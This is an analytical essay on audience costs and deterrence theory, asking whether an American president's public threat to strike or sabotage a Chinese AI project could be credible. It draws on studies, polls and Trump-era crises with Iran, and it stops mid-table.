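Comparing success rates for democracies and dictatorships measures the penalty only indirectly. Some researchers instead use structural estimation: they build a game in which the penalty is an unknown number, work out how governments would behave at each possible value, and choose the value that best fits what governments actually did. In principle, this method can estimate penalties that leaders avoided as well as those they incurred, which helps with the selection effect.

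Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, found in this way that leaders of all kinds face audience costs, but democratic leaders face larger ones. They concluded that the leader of a highly democratic state may even prefer war to concessions. Their data covered 1919 to 1939, and they assumed that the penalty changes linearly with a country's democracy score. Slantchev had warned against this kind of assumption because, in his theory, the penalty depends on whether institutions protect the media from political manipulation, and need not grow steadily as a country becomes more democratic.

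The country-by-country estimates mentioned earlier, from Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, do not rely on this assumption. They use monthly data on 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. At the start of each month, a pair is at peace, in a crisis or at war. Each government chooses a peaceful action, a crisis-level action such as a threat, or an attack, and the more hostile of the two choices determines the pair's situation the following month. A government incurs its audience cost if it chooses an action less hostile than the current situation while its opponent maintains or escalates the confrontation. If both de-escalate together, neither incurs the cost.

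A government that never withdraws first might fear a penalty, or it might gain from the conflict. The model therefore includes separate payoffs for being in a crisis or a war and for taking hostile actions, and these payoffs depend on factors such as trade, wealth and relative power. Governments in the model also look ahead, so one may accept a penalty this month if it expects a lasting peace afterwards. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then find the penalties and other values that make the recorded history of starting, escalating and abandoning disputes most likely.

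All the estimates imply that countries lose something by backing down. Democracies have larger penalties on average, but the correlation between democracy and the size of the penalty is weak, at 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco describe the usual stand-ins for audience costs as "fair, but underwhelming". Bangladesh, which counted as fairly democratic for most of the period, has one of the smallest penalties.

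Rivalry is a better predictor. Countries with more long-standing rivals tend to have smaller penalties, with a correlation of 0.32. The table shows the average penalty for several groups of countries, in units that are specific to the model and can't be compared with the approval ratings in survey experiments.

| Group of countries | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Strongly autocratic, with no formal means of removing the leader | 8 |
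| Strongly autocratic, with legal provisions for removing the leader | 12 |
| Others, with at least one rival | 14 |
| Others, no rival, directly elected leader | 17 |
| Others, no rival, no directly elected leader, free press | 17 |
| Others, no rival, no directly elected leader, no free press | 11 |

The United States is in the group with rivals and China is in the group with provisions for removal, so their group averages differ by only 2. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters who feel threatened by a rival give their leader more freedom to back down from a dangerous dispute. They offer this as a reason South Korea has a much smaller penalty than other advanced democracies, though they note that its dependence on the American military could also explain the difference.

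The last two rows fit Slantchev's theory that a free press increases audience costs, but they contain only about a tenth of the countries. Across all countries, the correlation between a free press and the penalty is 0.13, which could fairly easily be due to chance. The evidence for the rivalry result is stronger.

### How far the estimates depend on the model

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimate something broader than an audience cost in the sense used here, because they do not ask why a government dislikes backing down first. Their estimates could include voters' anger about a broken threat, but also voters' anger at losing the dispute or the government's worries about its reputation abroad. A government can even incur the penalty without having threatened anybody, because the target of a challenge also incurs it if it gives way first.

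They also treat each country's penalty as constant during a dispute, whereas in Fearon's model it grows. They assume the penalty is the same against every opponent, so the average for countries with rivals can't show whether American voters would be more forgiving of a retreat from China than of a retreat from a minor power.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also had to assume how much governments care about the future, because they could not reliably estimate this from the data. They assumed that a benefit next month is worth 90 per cent as much as the same benefit now, which makes a benefit a year away worth only about 28 per cent as much. A more patient government would put more weight on the peace that might follow a retreat, so a different rate could change the estimated penalties.

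Downes and Sechser's complaint about coding applies here too. The monthly records show how hostile each government's actions were, not whether it got what it wanted. If a country wins a concession and sends its troops home before its opponent does, the model may count it as having backed down.

The estimates support Fearon's view that larger penalties help a country prevail. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco find that increasing a country's penalty makes its opponent back down more often in 75 per cent of cases, counting each pair of countries twice, once from each country's point of view. However, they disagree with Kurizaki and Whang about whether larger penalties make a country more or less willing to start a dispute. The two studies use different periods and games, and Kurizaki and Whang's game lets the challenger incur the penalty only once.

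The 75 per cent figure comes from calculating how governments in the model would respond if a penalty changed, not from observing such a change and its effect on behaviour. In the model, each government also knows the size of its opponent's penalty and takes it into account, so the estimates can't show whether real governments notice such penalties.

### What the target has to notice

Suppose again that the American president has an audience cost of 4, but Chinese officials think her voters hardly care and estimate the cost at 1. They calculate a 25 per cent chance that she will strike, which is below the 40 per cent at which they would stop the project, so they continue. The real chance is 50 per cent. Without any audience cost it would have been 17 per cent, so the penalty has roughly tripled the risk of a strike without stopping the project.

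The opposite mistake would help her. If Chinese officials thought her audience cost was 4 when her voters didn't care at all, they would stop the project. Deterrence therefore depends on the penalty the target believes she would face.

Nasser and Bismarck both followed British politics and expected restraint because of it, which is closer to Kant's view of elected governments than to Fearon's. Survey experiments can show whether this reasoning is common.

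Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, asked Americans to compare countries in a dispute and judge which was more likely to stand firm. They randomly varied many of the countries' features to estimate each one's effect separately. Respondents relied heavily on military strength, the stakes, and each side's signals and past behaviour. They also expected democracies to back down more often than dictatorships.

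This finding is a serious problem for the idea that foreigners see elections as a source of credibility. It is less damaging to the idea that a public threat can tie a leader's hands, because that depends on how much the threat changes observers' estimates of whether the leader will stand firm. If people give a dictatorship a 60 per cent chance of standing firm and a democracy 45 per cent, and a public threat raises those figures to 65 and 60, they still think the democracy more likely to give way, but its threat has raised their estimate by 15 points rather than 5. Researchers looking for this kind of advantage have to compare the increases, not just the general reputations of the two types of government.

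The survey result also contrasts with Schultz's finding that targets resist democracies less often. This may be because the respondents were not responsible for a country's safety, whereas Schultz studied governments facing real challenges. Democracies may also have made more modest demands in ways his controls could not capture, so that targets gave way without thinking democracies especially resolute.

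To test whether experienced politicians judge threats differently from the public, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran an experiment with current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and with ordinary Israelis. Both groups thought a foreign leader was more likely to stand firm after either a signal that tied his hands or one that sank costs. The 2021 study also reports that a group of elite decision makers, like the American public, saw democracies as less resolute.

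Politicians are much harder to recruit than ordinary citizens, and the Knesset sample had fewer than a hundred people, too few for precise estimates about small groups within it. The experiment also doesn't show why the signals worked. Someone who hears a leader threaten war on television may believe the threat because voters would punish a retreat, or because the speech suggests that the leader cares about the dispute. Israel is also a democracy with long experience of military confrontation, and officials in an authoritarian government may understand elections less well or view them differently.

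The politicians also disagreed with one another about how credible a signal was. Their judgments depended on their general attitudes to foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. A president's public threat may therefore convince one member of a rival's leadership that she will strike, while a colleague with just as much experience thinks she is bluffing.

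## Can a threat against an AI project be public and clear enough to bind?

Voters can punish a president for an empty threat only if they know that she made it, that the rival crossed the red line, and that she then did nothing. Respondents in survey experiments learn all of this in a few sentences. Baum and Potter (2013) argue in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places* that voters outside a survey need some way of finding out.

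A threat against a data centre can be perfectly clear. In April 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and technology sites in the region if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that the video singled out Stargate, a huge AI facility that OpenAI and its partners are building, and showed satellite images of the site. Anybody following the news would know whether the United States had bombed an Iranian power plant, and whether the data centre was still standing a month later. But Iran was trying to deter an air raid. If a president threatened to act against AI development just as publicly, voters would find it much harder to tell whether the other side had defied her and whether she had responded.

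### What would count as crossing the line?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares MAIM with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. American governments have deliberately left their response to an invasion uncertain, but the invasion itself would be obvious to the public. MIRI argues that a red line works only if the rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing it, the government making the threat can monitor it, and both sides understand where it is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets similar requirements for deterring AI projects by sabotage, but leaves open which activities could meet them. For audience costs to make a threat binding, voters must also be able to recognise a breach, and they know far less than an intelligence agency.

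The computation used to train a model is the easiest trigger to express as a number. Large training runs currently need large data centres, which other governments can find. But the amount of computation is only loosely related to what the model can do. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold points to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025. Its developers had used much less money and infrastructure than their American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. A rival could use such improvements to reach a dangerous capability while staying below a computation limit. It could also hide its computing power underground or spread it across many sites, as Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

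A limit on capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, is closer to what governments fear, but MIRI points out that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding weaknesses in software. They can also improve a finished model considerably by training it further or giving it better tools, so a model that passed a test in March might fail it in June. And because a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, MIRI expects that the limit would have to cover ordinary commercial models. Voters would hear experts disagree about test results for a system that few outsiders had used.

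Hendrycks prefers to draw the line at automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. This is a recognisable activity, but a laboratory could automate its research gradually. Suppose AI systems do 40 per cent of the research at a Chinese laboratory in spring, 55 per cent in summer and 70 per cent in autumn. A president who has threatened to act against "fully automated" research can say each time that people are still involved. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), calls such gradual advances salami slicing, and notes that a government could also enlarge its training runs in steps too small to provoke its rival. MIRI adds that fully automated research may be only a short step from a decisive military advantage, leaving almost no time to respond.

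A president could also forbid a foreign government from using a powerful model it has not disclosed. That rule is easy to state, but outsiders can't tell a government that obeys it from one that breaks it competently. Arnold expects governments to hide their progress and perhaps to spread false information that understates it. American voters would probably learn of a breach only from a leak or from the president, who has a reason to keep quiet if she doesn't intend to strike.

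Salami slicing also happens in territorial disputes. MIRI mentions Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor can advance by steps too small to justify a war. But a government that wants to conquer Taiwan must eventually send an army across the strait, whereas a laboratory could go from useful software to superintelligence without doing anything that looks very different from what it did the month before.

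### Can a vague threat do the job?

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics in September 2025 with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They defend automated research as a usable red line, saying that most projections allow months or years between its start and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour constrain people without defining the word exactly.

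Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work, but they expect governments to make vague limits clearer by talking to one another. If talking fails, a government can use mild sabotage early on to show a rival that it has gone too far. Delaney similarly notes that NATO countries have no exact rule for when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

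This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM can't deter anyone without a precise red line. Chinese officials who think each further step carries some risk of sabotage have a reason to slow down, even if they don't know how large the risk is. The cyberattack example is weaker, since rivals may have left the American power grid alone for other reasons.

But leaving the threat vague removes most of the audience cost. A president who never said what she would do, or when, can't easily break her word, which is why leaders in past crises so often chose vague language. Hendrycks and Khoja can accept this because they don't rely on voters to make governments act, but a president whose rival doubts her resolve may have to rely on them.

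### A response that voters cannot see

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM, describes responses that escalate from covert sabotage to open attacks. A government would naturally start with covert sabotage, which carries the lowest risk of war. Suppose a Chinese laboratory passes the president's limit and its next training run is rumoured to have failed. Voters can't tell whether American agents corrupted the run, the engineers made a mistake, or the rumour is false, so they can't tell whether the president kept her word.

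Covert action therefore weakens the penalty even if voters despise empty threats. If sabotage and retreat look the same to the public, a president gains nothing at home by carrying out her threat. She can also do nothing and hint that she has acted in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing a project deters rivals either way. That may be true of the rival government, but voters can't credit or blame a president for something they can't trace to her.

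Sabotage that only partly succeeds would confuse matters further. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about a possible future, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. The sample is small and informal, but it suggests that a president could order sabotage, see the foreign project survive, and be unable to prove to voters that she had tried.

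The Chinese government might not expose her either. Soviet pilots fought American ones in the Korean War, and the CIA reported that up to 30,000 Russians were physically involved. Both governments kept this secret. In *Secret Wars*, which Winter-Levy reviews in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals hide such clashes because publicity would strengthen domestic hawks who want to escalate. He also argues that secrecy indicates that the intervening government wants to keep the fighting limited. Another reviewer, John Schuessler, notes in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020) that his explanation fits 12 of the 16 interventions in the book.

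Chinese leaders who discovered American sabotage could have the same motive to stay silent, since announcing it might oblige them to retaliate. The comparison is imperfect because Carson studied interventions in other countries' wars, and an attack on a laboratory in China would be harder to overlook. Commercial satellites, smartphones and amateur investigators have also made covert action harder to hide, as Winter-Levy observes, though they are much more likely to reveal a burned-out building than a corrupted file.

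### What a private threat gains and loses

If the public can see so little, a president might prefer to warn Chinese leaders privately. Presidents have often avoided publicity in a crisis. *Going Private* (Baum 2004) examined American behaviour in international crises from 1946 to 1994 and found that when national security interests were modest, presidents were less likely to speak publicly about a potential adversary unless they were quite confident of winning a fight. Baum argues that public attention makes a bad outcome more damaging, and that nobody can be sure how voters will react once a president has involved them. His finding about modest stakes does not imply that a president would keep quiet about superintelligence, but both of his reasons apply to an attack that might fail.

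A private threat creates no audience cost for the president, but it can be easier to obey. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, models a crisis in which both leaders answer to a domestic audience. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but it can be equally effective because the other leader can give way without being humiliated at home. Kurizaki illustrates this with the Alaska-Canada border dispute.

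In the worked example of an American threat to strike a Chinese AI project, continuing is worth 10 − 25p to the Chinese government, where p is the chance of a strike, so it stops when p is above 40 per cent. Suppose its leaders would also lose 5 at home by giving in to a public threat. They would then stop only if p was above 60 per cent. A public threat with a 50 per cent chance of a strike would fail, while a private one with a 45 per cent chance would work. The president would still need some way to make a private threat that believable, because without an audience cost the chance of a strike in the example is only 17 per cent.

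Private messages may also be clearer. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, statistically analysed more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. They compared public and private Soviet and East German statements with the White House's changing judgments of Soviet resolve. Private statements affected those judgments more than public ones did, and actions affected them most. Public statements varied more and gave a less focused impression because governments address many audiences in public. American monitors recorded over 10,700 public Soviet items about Berlin alone.

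This is some of the most direct evidence about what a threatened government noticed. But the statements came from Soviet and East German officials, who did not face competitive elections. American officials might have paid more attention to public threats from a leader whose voters could remove him, and Chinese officials might pay more attention to public threats from an American president.

Covert sabotage could itself make a private warning more believable. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) studied secret Soviet and American aid to the warring sides in Angola and Afghanistan, and found that adversaries noticed it and drew conclusions about resolve. The aid was costly, risked escalation and exposed leaders to political trouble at home. In *Article Review 76*, O'Rourke (2017) objects that open intervention usually costs more and carries greater risks of both escalation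 and trouble at home, so a rival might reasonably take secrecy as a sign of weakness. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only 6 overt ones. She says the stakes in most of the covert cases were too low to justify sending troops.

Her objection matters for MAIM because corrupting a training run proves only that a president is willing to corrupt training runs. The Chinese government could improve its cybersecurity and still doubt that the president would send bombers. If its engineers blame a software bug, the government won't even learn that the president was willing to sabotage the run.

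### How much of the penalty survives?

In the worked example, a public threat that voters could monitor perfectly had an audience cost of 4 and a 50 per cent chance of a strike, and the Chinese government stopped. Now suppose the public learns of a breach only half the time. When it does, it accepts the president's excuse half the time, perhaps because she cites new intelligence, an explanation that has softened voters' judgments in experiments. She then suffers the penalty in one case out of four, so the expected penalty is

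4 × ½ × ½ = 1.

With a penalty of 1, the chance of a strike falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the Chinese government no longer stops.

| Chance the public learns of the breach | Chance it rejects the excuse | Expected penalty | Chance of a strike | What the Chinese government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4 | 50% | Stops |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 33% | Continues |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 25% | Continues |
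| 90% | 80% | 2.9 | 41% | Stops |

The threat needs an expected penalty of at least 2.8, so the president must expect to suffer the full penalty of 4 at least 70 per cent of the time. If the two chances in the table were equal, each would have to be about 84 per cent. Angrier voters could make up for poor information, but if she suffers the penalty in only one case out of four, the penalty would have to be 11.2, compared with 2.8 if it were certain.

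This assumes that the president never strikes by mistake. Arnold imagines American agencies seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that she will strike even if they stop, which would leave them 15 worse off. Stopping is then worth −1.5 to them, and they will stop only if they think continuing carries more than a 46 per cent chance of a strike. Poor observation makes stopping less attractive and also reduces the penalty for an empty threat.

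### Making a breach harder to ignore

A president could publish a numerical threshold, such as a maximum amount of computation for one training run, which would leave less room for excuses. But a rival could then safely work right up to the limit. The president would also have to revise the number as algorithms improved, and each revision would give her a chance to quietly abandon the original threat.

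MIRI recommends drawing the line earlier, when a country starts making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in large data centres. Chip factories and large data centres are relatively easy to see. MIRI accepts that such a rule would delay some of the benefits of AI. It might also make the president less willing to strike, since she would be attacking something that was not yet dangerous. If her payoff from striking lay between −12 and 0 instead of between −10 and 2, even the full penalty of 4 would give only a 33 per cent chance of a strike. The Chinese government would see that she was less willing and carry on. Voters might also punish her less for refusing to start a war over a chip factory.

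A leader could instead prove a breach by publishing intelligence. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that governments often want to reveal violations of international rules but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. If she withholds the details, she protects her sources but may not be believed, as Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* explains. Publicity can also weaken the rule itself. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, also by Carnegie and Carson, argues from nuclear cases that announcing a violation shows other governments how common cheating is and makes the cheater look more threatening to them.

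Inspectors could settle many factual disputes, and a formal finding that China had broken an agreement would be public, unlike a secret assessment. Carnegie and Carson think a properly equipped international organisation could also use sensitive intelligence without revealing it, although the public would then have to take the organisation's word. The main difficulty is getting inspectors in. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular if the threat depends on a red line that nobody can monitor without inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments are unlikely to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that pressure from rivals could provide one. Arnold warns that close observation could help a rival steal the technology as well as monitor it, and China would presumably ask to inspect American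 laboratories in return.

Naming a particular facility would be simpler. If a president threatened to destroy a specific data centre unless it closed by June, newspapers could buy satellite pictures of it in July and print them. It would be hard for her to pretend that she had acted. But she would have committed herself to an open attack, and the rival could protect the facility or move the work.

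Iran's threat against Stargate illustrates the problem. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Emirates are replacing a single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Iran had already damaged other data centres in the country, so the threat may not have been the only reason. Hendrycks and Khoja would point out that such precautions leave less money for research. But the precautions also make a strike less likely to succeed. In the first section's example, if dispersing the project halved the chance that bombing would stop it, the penalty needed to make the president strike would rise from 20 to 40.

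## Could an American president be bound by a threat against a Chinese AI project?

Suppose a president publicly sets a clear limit on Chinese AI and threatens to strike if a laboratory in China crosses it. The threat binds her only if she expects someone at home to punish her for backing down. Voters could do so, but so could her own party, the opposition, Congress and investors, and some of them might instead punish her for striking.

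### Who would punish a retreat?

Voters have limited power over a second-term president such as Donald Trump, because the Constitution bars him from running again. They can still punish his party in the November 2026 congressional elections. Brookings notes that a president's approval typically influences such elections, but also that Republicans in Congress "moved in lockstep" with Trump during 2025. Those Republicans would probably also defend him if he backed down from a threat, at least in public.

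Ordinary Republicans may be less forgiving. During the 2016 presidential transition, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf ran an experiment, reported in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, in which Trump, Barack Obama or simply "The President" abandoned a threat. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally. Either man could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him. But voters in both parties have since had years to get used to Trump's threats.

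The opposition would benefit from publicising a retreat, but it may not have wanted the attack. In June 2025 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, mocked Trump for "folding" in talks with Iran. According to The American Conservative's *Trump's Adaptability Is a Virtue, Not a Vice*, about two dozen peace groups wrote to Schumer in protest, and Trump bombed Iran's nuclear sites twenty days after the taunt. There is no evidence that the taunt influenced him. A Democrat who mocked a president for not bombing China would risk a similar quarrel with her own side. Congress could punish a retreat by holding hearings or obstructing the president's other plans, but many members would have at least as much reason to do that if the president attacked China without consulting them.

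Investors have generally welcomed retreats. In 2025, share prices fell when Trump announced large tariffs and rose when he withdrew them, according to The New Republic's *"TACO" Trump Is a Dangerous Mirage*. To Vima (2026) reported that oil prices fell sharply and stock futures rose when he called off an attack on Iran in April 2026. A president who watches the markets would have a strong reason not to carry out a threat against a trading partner as large as China.

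### Fear of AI, rivalry with China and support for force

A president seeking public support for a threat could appeal to rivalry with China or to fear of AI, both of which are widespread. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of respondents rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats.

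Fear of AI is spread more evenly between the parties. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 61 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. Of the likely voters surveyed, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. That figure may be inflated, because people readily agree with statements that sound prudent. But Quinnipiac University (2026) also found growing unease, with 55 per cent of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent a year earlier.

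Neither attitude comes close to support for a strike. People who fear AI may want the government to restrain American companies first. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Concern about China also competes with domestic concerns. Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) found that 54 per cent of voters thought new data centres were not worth the strain on electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29 per cent thought them important for national security and competition with China. Voters who won't accept that strain to stay ahead of China may also be reluctant to accept a war.

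No major poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked Americans whether they would support using force to stop a foreign AI project. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, asked instead about military uses of AI, such as identifying targets for air strikes. Gallup asked a slightly more relevant question. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that support for developing autonomous weapons rose from 39 to 53 per cent when respondents imagined other countries doing it first. However, those respondents supported matching a rival's weapons, which is much less dangerous than bombing the rival.

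Support for defending Taiwan is probably the best available proxy for support for a strike on a Chinese AI project. *Americans Dislike China, Waver on Whether To Help Taiwan* (Boyer, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which less than 40 per cent of Americans supported using military force to protect the island. Support for a strike on an AI laboratory could be lower, because training a model is not an invasion. Voters might still favour a strike if they came to believe that the model threatened their own lives, but many would have to rely on politicians to tell them whether it did. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was ahead in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and 33 per cent weren't sure.

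### An experiment that would fill the gap

There also appears to be no published survey experiment on a president who threatens a foreign AI project and then backs down. The existing experiments mostly concern invasions, where voters can see the victim and the invading forces.

A suitable experiment would tell all participants that a Chinese laboratory was about to hand its research over to AI systems, and that the president's advisers considered this dangerous. It would need at least four groups. Three would read stories like those in the invasion experiments, in which the president stays out, threatens to bomb the laboratory and does so, or threatens to bomb it and doesn't. The fourth would read that she bombs it without warning. Comparing the two groups that read about a bombing would show whether a threat changes how voters judge an attack, which the invasion experiments couldn't test.

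Researchers could then vary the features that set AI apart. In some versions of the story, experts could disagree about whether the laboratory had crossed the line, or the president could cite new intelligence to excuse her retreat. Other versions could replace bombs with covert sabotage. The stories should also describe China's response, because people who approve of a strike that went unanswered might condemn one that led to attacks on American ports.

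This would take about 2,800 people, 700 for each of the four stories, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points on a seven-point approval scale. That assumes a standard deviation of about 2 points, as in the seven-country study of invasions. Detecting a gap of the same size between Republicans' and Democrats' reactions would take about four times as many people. A follow-up interview a month later could show whether respondents who were angry with the president still remembered why.

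### Threats and retreats since April 2025

Until someone runs such an experiment, Trump's second term offers the most recent evidence. His approval has moved for many reasons, including prices, immigration and other news, so a rise or fall after a threat can't be attributed to the threat alone.

In April 2025 Trump announced very high "Liberation Day" tariffs on imports, then backed down from many of them within days. The columnist Douthat (2025), in *Trump should embrace the TACO; it actually serves him*, observed that Trump's approval had fallen towards where Joe Biden's stood after the withdrawal from Afghanistan, then recovered as Trump moved away from his most extreme tariffs on China. Douthat credited the retreats for the recovery, but Trump was also distancing himself from Elon Musk and criticising Vladimir Putin at the time, and either could have helped.

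Even if Douthat is right, tariffs are a poor guide to military threats. *Trade Rage* (Casler and Clark, 2021) reports survey experiments run in 2019, during an earlier trade war with China. Americans thought less of a president who threatened tariffs, but they generally supported backing down, apparently because they expected to pay higher prices if he didn't. In the 2023 invasion experiment, by contrast, Americans favoured a president who carried out the threat. A threat against China could resemble either case, since a military strike would also disrupt trade.

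Trump had also warned Iran for years about its nuclear programme, and in June 2025 he bombed its nuclear sites. His popularity showed no lasting change. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that his approval in Reuters/Ipsos polls largely held around 40 per cent from that summer until the following spring.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran. The Week's *Trump's jumbled doctrine of global force emerges* described this as Trump carrying out a longstanding threat. Reuters' *One in Four Americans Support Strike on Iran* (2026), however, reported that 27 per cent of Americans approved of the strikes and 43 per cent disapproved. By late March his overall approval had fallen from 40 to 36 per cent, according to L'Orient Today's *Trump's approval hits new 36 percent low as fuel prices surge* (2026), which cited fuel prices as well as the war. The Philadelphia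 Inquirer's *Most Americans say U.S. military action against Iran has gone too far* (2026) reported that a different pollster found his approval steady at about the same time, even though most respondents thought the military action had gone too far.

The retreat closest to the theory's empty threat came on 7 April. Trump had set Iran a deadline to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of the Persian Gulf's oil, and threatened to attack bridges, power plants and other civilian targets if it did not. That day he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Less than two hours before the deadline, he accepted a two-week ceasefire. Reuters' *Trump says he has agreed to two-week ceasefire with Iran* (2026) called this his latest example of backing down. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 April put his approval at 36 per cent, unchanged from a month earlier, according to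 Business Recorder. A week later it was 34 per cent, and Lange (2026) linked the fall to the cost of living and an unpopular war.

Those figures could hide an audience cost if the ceasefire pleased people who feared a wider war, the empty threat annoyed others, and the two reactions cancelled out. Voters could also disagree about whether the threat was empty. The Associated Press's *Trump pulls back on Iran threats* (2026) reports that Trump made the ceasefire conditional on Iran reopening the strait and that Iran's Supreme National Security Council accepted a ceasefire, so his supporters could say the threat had worked. *Trump warns a 'whole civilization will die tonight'* (Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that American forces had also hit military targets on Kharg Island, an Iranian oil hub, on the day of the deadline. Yet at the end of April Iran was still preventing most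 oil shipments from leaving the Gulf, according to Internazionale's *Exclusive-Trump approval sinks to new low* (2026).

Despite these uncertainties, this record shows a cost of fighting more clearly than a cost of retreating. Most Americans never approved of the war with Iran, and no poll shows a clear drop in the president's approval after the ceasefire.

### "Trump Always Chickens Out"

The Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong coined the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out", in May 2025, according to Schwartz's *The TACO moments that have defined Trump's second term so far* (2026). Armstrong was writing about investors who expected Trump to withdraw his tariffs. Drezner's *The Bully's Pulpit Comes Home* describes how another Financial Times columnist, Gideon Rachman, extended the idea to threats of force.

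If the label is accurate, retreating may now do little political damage. In the earlier example of voters judging a leader's competence, a single retreat cut their estimate of the chance that she was a good judge of crises from 50 to 25 per cent. If their estimate had already been 10 per cent, another retreat would cut it only to about 4. Voters who never expected the leader to act also won't be very disappointed when she backs down.

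Some of Trump's supporters even see his reversals as a skill. The Republican strategist Cesar Conda told the Washington Examiner (*TACO or tactical?*, 2026) that Trump creates uncertainty on purpose, watches how the other side reacts, and adjusts. Douthat thinks that swing voters like Trump to pressure institutions they distrust, as long as he backs down when he meets resistance. A president whose supporters reward flexibility can make threats freely, but she can't point to the risk of losing their support as proof that she means them.

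The other reading is that the label has led people to ignore threats that Trump carried out. The New Republic's columnist argues that Trump had not chickened out in April 2026, because he had already started a destructive war. Stratfor cites data showing at least 626 American airstrikes between his return to office and the end of 2025, compared with 555 in Biden's entire term. Jeremy Shapiro studied Trump's habits carefully in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *The bully's pulpit*, yet shortly before the June 2025 strikes he considered an American attack on Iran unlikely.

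Shapiro's comparison of Trump's threats with his uses of force remains relevant to China. It found that Trump usually acted after a specific provocation, with a limited objective and little risk of escalation. He rarely carried out threats against nuclear-armed or otherwise strong states. Iran was stronger than most of Trump's earlier targets, but it had no nuclear weapons. A strike on a Chinese data centre would carry far more risk of escalation than any attack in Shapiro's data. The pattern also suggests that Trump responded mainly to the danger of each operation, and there is no sign that fear of breaking his word made him fight when he would have preferred not to.

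The taunt could still make it personally harder for him to back down. He reacted angrily when a reporter asked about it, and Democrats then repeated it all week. Dennis (2025), who runs a progressive opposition research group, urged them to stop. A president who hates being called a coward may carry out a threat even if backing down would do little damage to his approval rating, and foreign governments would have to guess how much the insult bothers him.

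### If voters dislike the strike too

In the worked example, a penalty of 4 for backing down gave a 50 per cent chance of a strike, enough to make the Chinese government stop its project. That figure left out how voters would react to the strike itself.

If she also loses 3 in support by striking, the chance that she strikes falls to 25 per cent, as in the earlier comparison with a dictator, and the Chinese government continues the project. Without a threat, no president in the example would now strike, so the threat has created a one in four risk of war without stopping the project.

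If a is the penalty for backing down and s is the support the president loses by striking, the earlier formula for the chance of a strike becomes (2 + a − s)/12, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. The Chinese government stops when this chance is at least 40 per cent, which requires a to be at least 2.8 + s.

| Support lost by striking (s) | Chance of a strike with a penalty of 4 | Penalty needed to stop the project |
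|---|---|---|
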